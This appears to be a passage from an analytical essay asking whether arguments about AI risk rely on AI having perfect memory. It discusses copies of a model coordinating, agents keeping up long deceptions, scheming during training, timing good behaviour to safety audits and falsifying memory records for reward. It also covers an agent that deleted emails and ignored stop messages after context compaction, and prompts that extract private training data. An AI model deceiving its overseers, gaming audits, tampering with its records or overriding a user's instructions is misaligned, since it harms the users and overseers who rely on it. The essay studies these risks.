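In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom describes a billion copies that synchronize so that all of them "know everything that any instance learned during the previous hour." Taken literally, this requires perfect access and persistence, but the copies would still have an advantage if much of the information were lost. If a thousand copies each learn one useful thing an hour and 40 percent of it is lost in the exchange, each copy still gains about 600 useful things an hour, compared with the one it would have learned alone.

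The volume of information is a bigger obstacle than the loss of information. If a million copies each wrote a 100-token note every hour, they would produce 100 million tokens an hour, a hundred times more than fits in a million-token context window. Either the copies would have to search the notes, with the failures that search brings, or developers would have to train the contents into the shared weights.

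Copies could also work together well because they share a goal, an advantage that has little to do with memory. Bostrom calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", and lists its lack of internal conflict separately from memory sharing. Sotala explains the advantage with a problem from economics: in a large group of people, everyone benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Copies built without self-interest would have no such reason, and Sotala thinks they could "share the same goal system, and co-operate perfectly with one another".

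Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that this requires a "non-indexical" goal, one that does not refer to whoever holds it. Two copies share a goal if both want a factory to keep running, but they are rivals if each wants to own it.

Copies of a chatbot have the same weights, so they will usually respond to the same request in much the same way, even if they have no memory of one another. If the response is harmful, the harm can occur in thousands of places at once. But acting alike is not enough to divide up a job. Two copies told to carry a sofa might both go to the same end unless each can find out what the other is doing. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July had coordinated through a shared message board, which served as their external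 memory.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more modest assumption about copies in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a powerful AI that can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". His definition does not mention pooled memory, and people collaborate through meetings and files even though they forget a lot.

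### A hidden plan that lasts for many sessions

DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that giving agents better memory would itself create dangers. Episodic memory is memory of events that someone took part in, such as a trip to Paris, rather than of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. DeChant argues that an agent with a multi-stage plan would have to "keep track of both what it has done" and what it has told people about it. Simpler deception needs no such record, since an agent can deny every bad action without knowing whether it did it.

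The record for a long deception could be short, perhaps a page with the plan and the false statements made so far, but it would have to be accurate. An honest agent that forgets last month's report can look at the facts again and give the same account, while a deceptive agent has only its own record to keep its false statements consistent. Suppose an agent gives 50 reports in a year, and each has a 2 percent chance of contradicting an earlier one. It would get through the year without a contradiction only about 36 percent of the time. With a 0.1 percent chance per report, that would rise to about 95 percent. The argument about long deception is therefore more sensitive to memory errors than the other four, although a contradiction exposes the agent only if somebody compares the reports.

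DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation. The model strategically deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for written reasoning. DeChant treats the scratchpad as a crude form of memory, but it also let the model think, so the experiment can't show that remembering caused the increase. The experiment also didn't test whether the model could keep up a story from one session to the next.

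A plan might last without any record. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers models that behave well in training because doing so could help them, or other AI systems, gain power later. He gives a subjective probability of about 25 percent that this motive would be a substantial part of why a model performs well, if the model is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has had ordinary training on varied, long, real-world tasks.

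Those conditions concern a model's goals and what it can work out. If training had put such a goal in the weights, the model could arrive at the same plan in every session. In the same way, a patient with amnesia who distrusts doctors might decide every morning to hide his symptoms, without remembering that he hid them the day before. The model's goal persists because its weights do, and computers copy weights exactly. But the model can't recreate a plan this way if the plan depends on past events. If only one of two engineers believed a false explanation, the model can't work out in a new session which one it was.

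DeChant also thinks that episodic memory would improve situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. An agent that remembered earlier safety audits might learn when they usually happen and behave well only then. Imperfect memory would be enough for this. If audits always came on the first Monday of the month, an agent that remembered eight of the last twelve could still spot the pattern.

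Storing memories outside the model lets people interfere with such a plan. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history exists mainly in the records its operators keep. DeChant concludes that this history would be the easiest information to withhold from an agent. He proposes that people should be able to read, add to and delete an agent's memories and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them. Under those rules, operators could find a hidden plan if the agent wrote it down.

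### Weighing more considerations than an opponent

Sotala worries that digital minds with goals unlike humanity's could end up with more "optimization power", meaning a general ability to achieve goals. A larger equivalent of working memory would contribute to this, because "more things could be taken into account when considering a decision". He notes that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and takes this to suggest that more parallel computing power could make a mind more intelligent in general. The analogy is loose, because a correlation among animals is weak evidence of what extra processors would do for a very different kind of mind.

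The argument needs only that an AI can consider more at once than its human rivals can. Five considerations form 10 pairs that might affect each other, while 50 form 1,225. A mind that overlooked a fifth of those 50 would still have 780 pairs to work with. These numbers exaggerate the advantage, since people also use paper, computers and teams to keep track of what they can't hold in their heads.

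Having many facts available is also different from weighing them together. In Yen and colleagues' tests, models that could find almost any sentence in a very long text often did no better than simple guessing when an answer depended on many changes. A million-token context window is therefore not the kind of working memory that Bostrom and Sotala describe, and it does not prove that their prediction has come true. Even if such working memory never appeared, digital minds could still have an advantage from speed or numbers.

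### Expert knowledge in the wrong hands

Amodei argues that killing on a large scale with biological weapons takes both motive and ability. He thinks the two rarely occur together, because someone with the training to release a plague usually has a career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI, as "a genius in everyone's pocket", would give the ability to people who have only the motive.

Amodei is concerned about a model that guides an untrained person through a complicated process over weeks or months and helps when something goes wrong, much as technical support helps someone with a faulty computer. He writes that his concern "is not merely fixed or static knowledge," such as a model would have from memorizing the relevant textbooks.

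Such a model would need broad knowledge and the ability to recall it, but it would not need to remember the exact wording of its sources. It could look up facts it failed to recall, as specialists do. Although the project is long, the model would need to remember little between sessions, because the user can keep notes and supply them again each time.

Imperfect recall would still be an obstacle. Amodei says the process involves steps that are not widely known, and models are worst at recalling facts that few people have written about. If a model invented a missing step, an expert might notice, but a beginner probably would not. How well the model can detect gaps in its own recall therefore matters a great deal to this argument.

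This gives some protection, but little that anyone should count on, because newer models make fewer errors and some decline to answer far more often. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. These are the company's own figures, but the models it measured had worse memories than 2026 models.

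Developers can't easily solve the problem by making a model forget. DeChant notes that nobody has a consistently reliable way to delete information from a trained model's weights, and that an agent with internet access could find much of it again. Anthropic instead runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. Amodei says the classifier accounts for close to 5 percent of the total cost of producing answers for some models.

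The objection Amodei considers best is that most people who would want to carry out such an attack may not have the patience for months of work, even with a model to guide them. This objection has nothing to do with memory. He replies that a lack of patience is flimsy protection, because the motive has to appear only once.

### A complete record of a person

Amodei also worries that a government with powerful AI could "read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications" and draw up a complete list of people who disagree with it. A model needs hardly any memory of its own to do this. It can read one message, label it as critical of the government, save the label with the sender's name in a database, and start the next message with an empty context window. Ordinary software can then sort billions of labels by sender. The archive has to meet the tests of capacity and access, but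 the messages don't need to enter the model's weights.

Such a system could do harm even if it made many mistakes. Suppose a country has 50 million people, of whom 1 percent, or 500,000, oppose the government. A system that finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will list 400,000 opponents and 495,000 other people, so more than half of the people on the list will be there by mistake. That is too inaccurate for a government that cares about justice, but a government could still use the list to frighten its citizens.

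Persuasion depends more on lasting memory than on perfect memory. Amodei imagines a personal AI agent that "gets to know you over years" and uses that knowledge to shape its user's opinions. A close friend can do this without remembering every conversation, and the agent might need only a few facts, such as what the user is afraid of and whom she trusts. Errors could reduce its influence. If it asked how her father was doing a month after she had described his funeral, she might stop confiding in it.

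Some privacy risks come from inference instead of recall. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that works out a detailed and accurate model of someone's "inner thoughts and personality from readily observable public behavior". Such an AI could reveal things the person had never said or written. Deleting old conversations would help little while the public behavior remained available.

Designers can also use forgetting to protect people. Bostrom and Shulman suggest checking private computers for serious crimes with a digital inspector that has full access, reports whether it found criminal activity, and then discards its memories of everything else. DeChant gives the opposite example of a household robot whose memories let one family member spy on the others.

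### The five arguments side by side

Persuasion has its own row because it needs different things from surveillance.

| Argument | Tests it needs | Would good memory be enough? | What remains if recall is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies pool all their experience | Access, persistence | Yes | Most of the gain from sharing, and copies that act alike because their weights are the same |
| A hidden plan lasts for many sessions | Persistence, access, fidelity for a few facts | Only if errors are very rare | Simple denial, and plans that each session can work out again |
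| A larger working memory brings strategic superiority | Capacity, in the sense of how much a mind weighs at once | Yes, if it is better than that of human rivals | Possible advantages in speed and numbers |
| Expert knowledge helps people cause mass harm | Capacity, access, awareness of gaps | Mostly, because a model can look things up | Help with solving problems, along with some bad advice |
| A complete record serves surveillance | Capacity, access | Yes | A searchable archive that also incriminates innocent people |
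| A complete record serves persuasion | Persistence, access | Yes | Influence based on a few important facts |

### Whether the arguments rely on perfect memory

The skeptic's objection applies to some of the wording. Bostrom describes copies that know "everything" any of them learned, and Amodei describes a complete list of dissenters. Either could write "most" instead and reach nearly the same conclusion.

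The objection does not apply to a text that draws some of the most alarming conclusions about AI. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never need to sleep, and can "make copies of themselves and trade experiences". They do not mention flawless recall.

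Their estimate of speed compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a computer needed a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one firing, at a billion switches a second it could do the work of a million firings a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron.

A mind that fast could make up for a poor memory by looking things up again. A book that takes a person ten hours to reread would take it 3.6 seconds. Trading experiences requires some memory, because a mind has to record an experience before passing it on, but the record needn't be complete. The larger argument could still be wrong, because Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what physics allows, which is much easier to establish than what developers will build or what such a mind would do.

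Defenders of these arguments can also reply that the limits of present systems don't refute claims about future ones. Bostrom writes about what digital minds "could" do, so he isn't contradicted by a finding that a 2026 model loses track of a parcel. Fixed weights and lossy summaries are features of current designs, and developers are working to change both.

That reply is weaker when an author expects the dangerous system to resemble current ones. Amodei says that powerful AI will likely be similar in form to today's language models, although he allows for a different architecture. He also expects it to work on its own for days or weeks, which requires more persistence than a model has without a scaffold. So his argument depends on memory, but only on memory good enough for an employee on a project of a few weeks. Agents that keep their work in files can already do some of this.

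DeChant doubts that longer context windows alone would be enough for agents that operate for much longer. Rereading an entire history before every action would be very inefficient, decades of activity probably would not fit, and accuracy might fall as the text grew. A threat model involving an agent with years of experience therefore assumes further progress in memory, and its author ought to say what kind.

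### When an agent loses its instructions

An AI system can do harm by forgetting. People who picture a flawless machine memory may overlook this and tend to worry instead about what the system might remember. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. In instructions that Willison quotes on his blog, she asked for suggestions about what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

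The agent had worked well for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue says this is when the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting emails. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

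Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They asked an agent based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox and to do nothing until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not give it permission to delete anything. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterward.

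Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped it (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 percent). This supports Yue's explanation, although nobody can be certain what happened in her case.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary can also misstate the task. In one session, the task was to make suggestions, as in Yue's case, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

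Wang and colleagues then wrote 15 instructions of this kind, which they call side constraints, and placed them in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The summaries kept only 17 percent of them on average. In the tool-using sessions, the summaries kept about 90 percent of the instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer at 100,000.

On average, constraints seem to survive compaction much more often in real programming sessions. Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints in 44 sessions between users and Claude Code, and judged that 81 percent survived the next compaction. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and inserted their instructions into often unrelated material, which probably explains much of the difference.

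The summaries still lost 37 percent of the instructions about what not to do or touch. The overall loss came out at 24.5 percent instead of 19 when a second AI model judged the same summaries.

A missing rule does not always explain bad behavior. When Salle and colleagues' agents cheated at rebuilding a program, they started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context window. An agent that has already started cheating may also be less likely to include the rules in its compaction summary.

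A better memory would make agents safer here, even if it were imperfect. Wang and colleagues built a tool that picks out a user's constraints, stores them separately and adds them back after each compaction. In all three kinds of session, the tool kept more than 90 percent of the constraints, and the model followed them in 93 to 96 percent of tests.

### Invented records that people trust

Believing that a model has perfect memory is especially dangerous when the model fills a gap with something that looks like a record. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. He later said he had not realized ChatGPT could invent cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

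The lawyer had treated the chatbot as if it were searching a legal database. When he asked it to check its own answer, it had no court decision to look up, so he needed a record from another source.

The same mistake could become more serious as agents do more work without supervision. DeChant expects people won't be able to watch everything agents do and will have to rely on what the agents remember and report. But an agent with incomplete notes might describe a check it never carried out, much as ChatGPT described decisions that no court had made.

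An agent might also have a reason to falsify its record. DeChant warns that if an agent's reward depended on the performance it reported from memory, it might get a higher reward by changing the memory than by doing better work. He therefore wants agents to be unable to edit their memories. This restriction would not prevent an agent from making unintentional mistakes when it first writes a memory, so a person checking its work would also need logs that ordinary software produces automatically.

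### Private text that leaks

A model can forget nearly all of its training text and still repeat a private detail word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and selected 1,800 passages that it might have memorized. They confirmed that 604 came from its training data. One contained a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. Some memorized passages appeared in only one training document, though often many times within it.

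Later chatbots have more training in what to refuse, but that training does not remove the information stored in their weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced passages from its training text, including people's contact details.

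Neither attack needed a model with perfect memory. An attacker can generate many passages and keep the few that look like real records, so even a low rate of memorization can expose someone. Models also memorize unevenly, which makes the risk hard to assess in advance, because a developer can't tell from the size of the training text which phone numbers a model will repeat.
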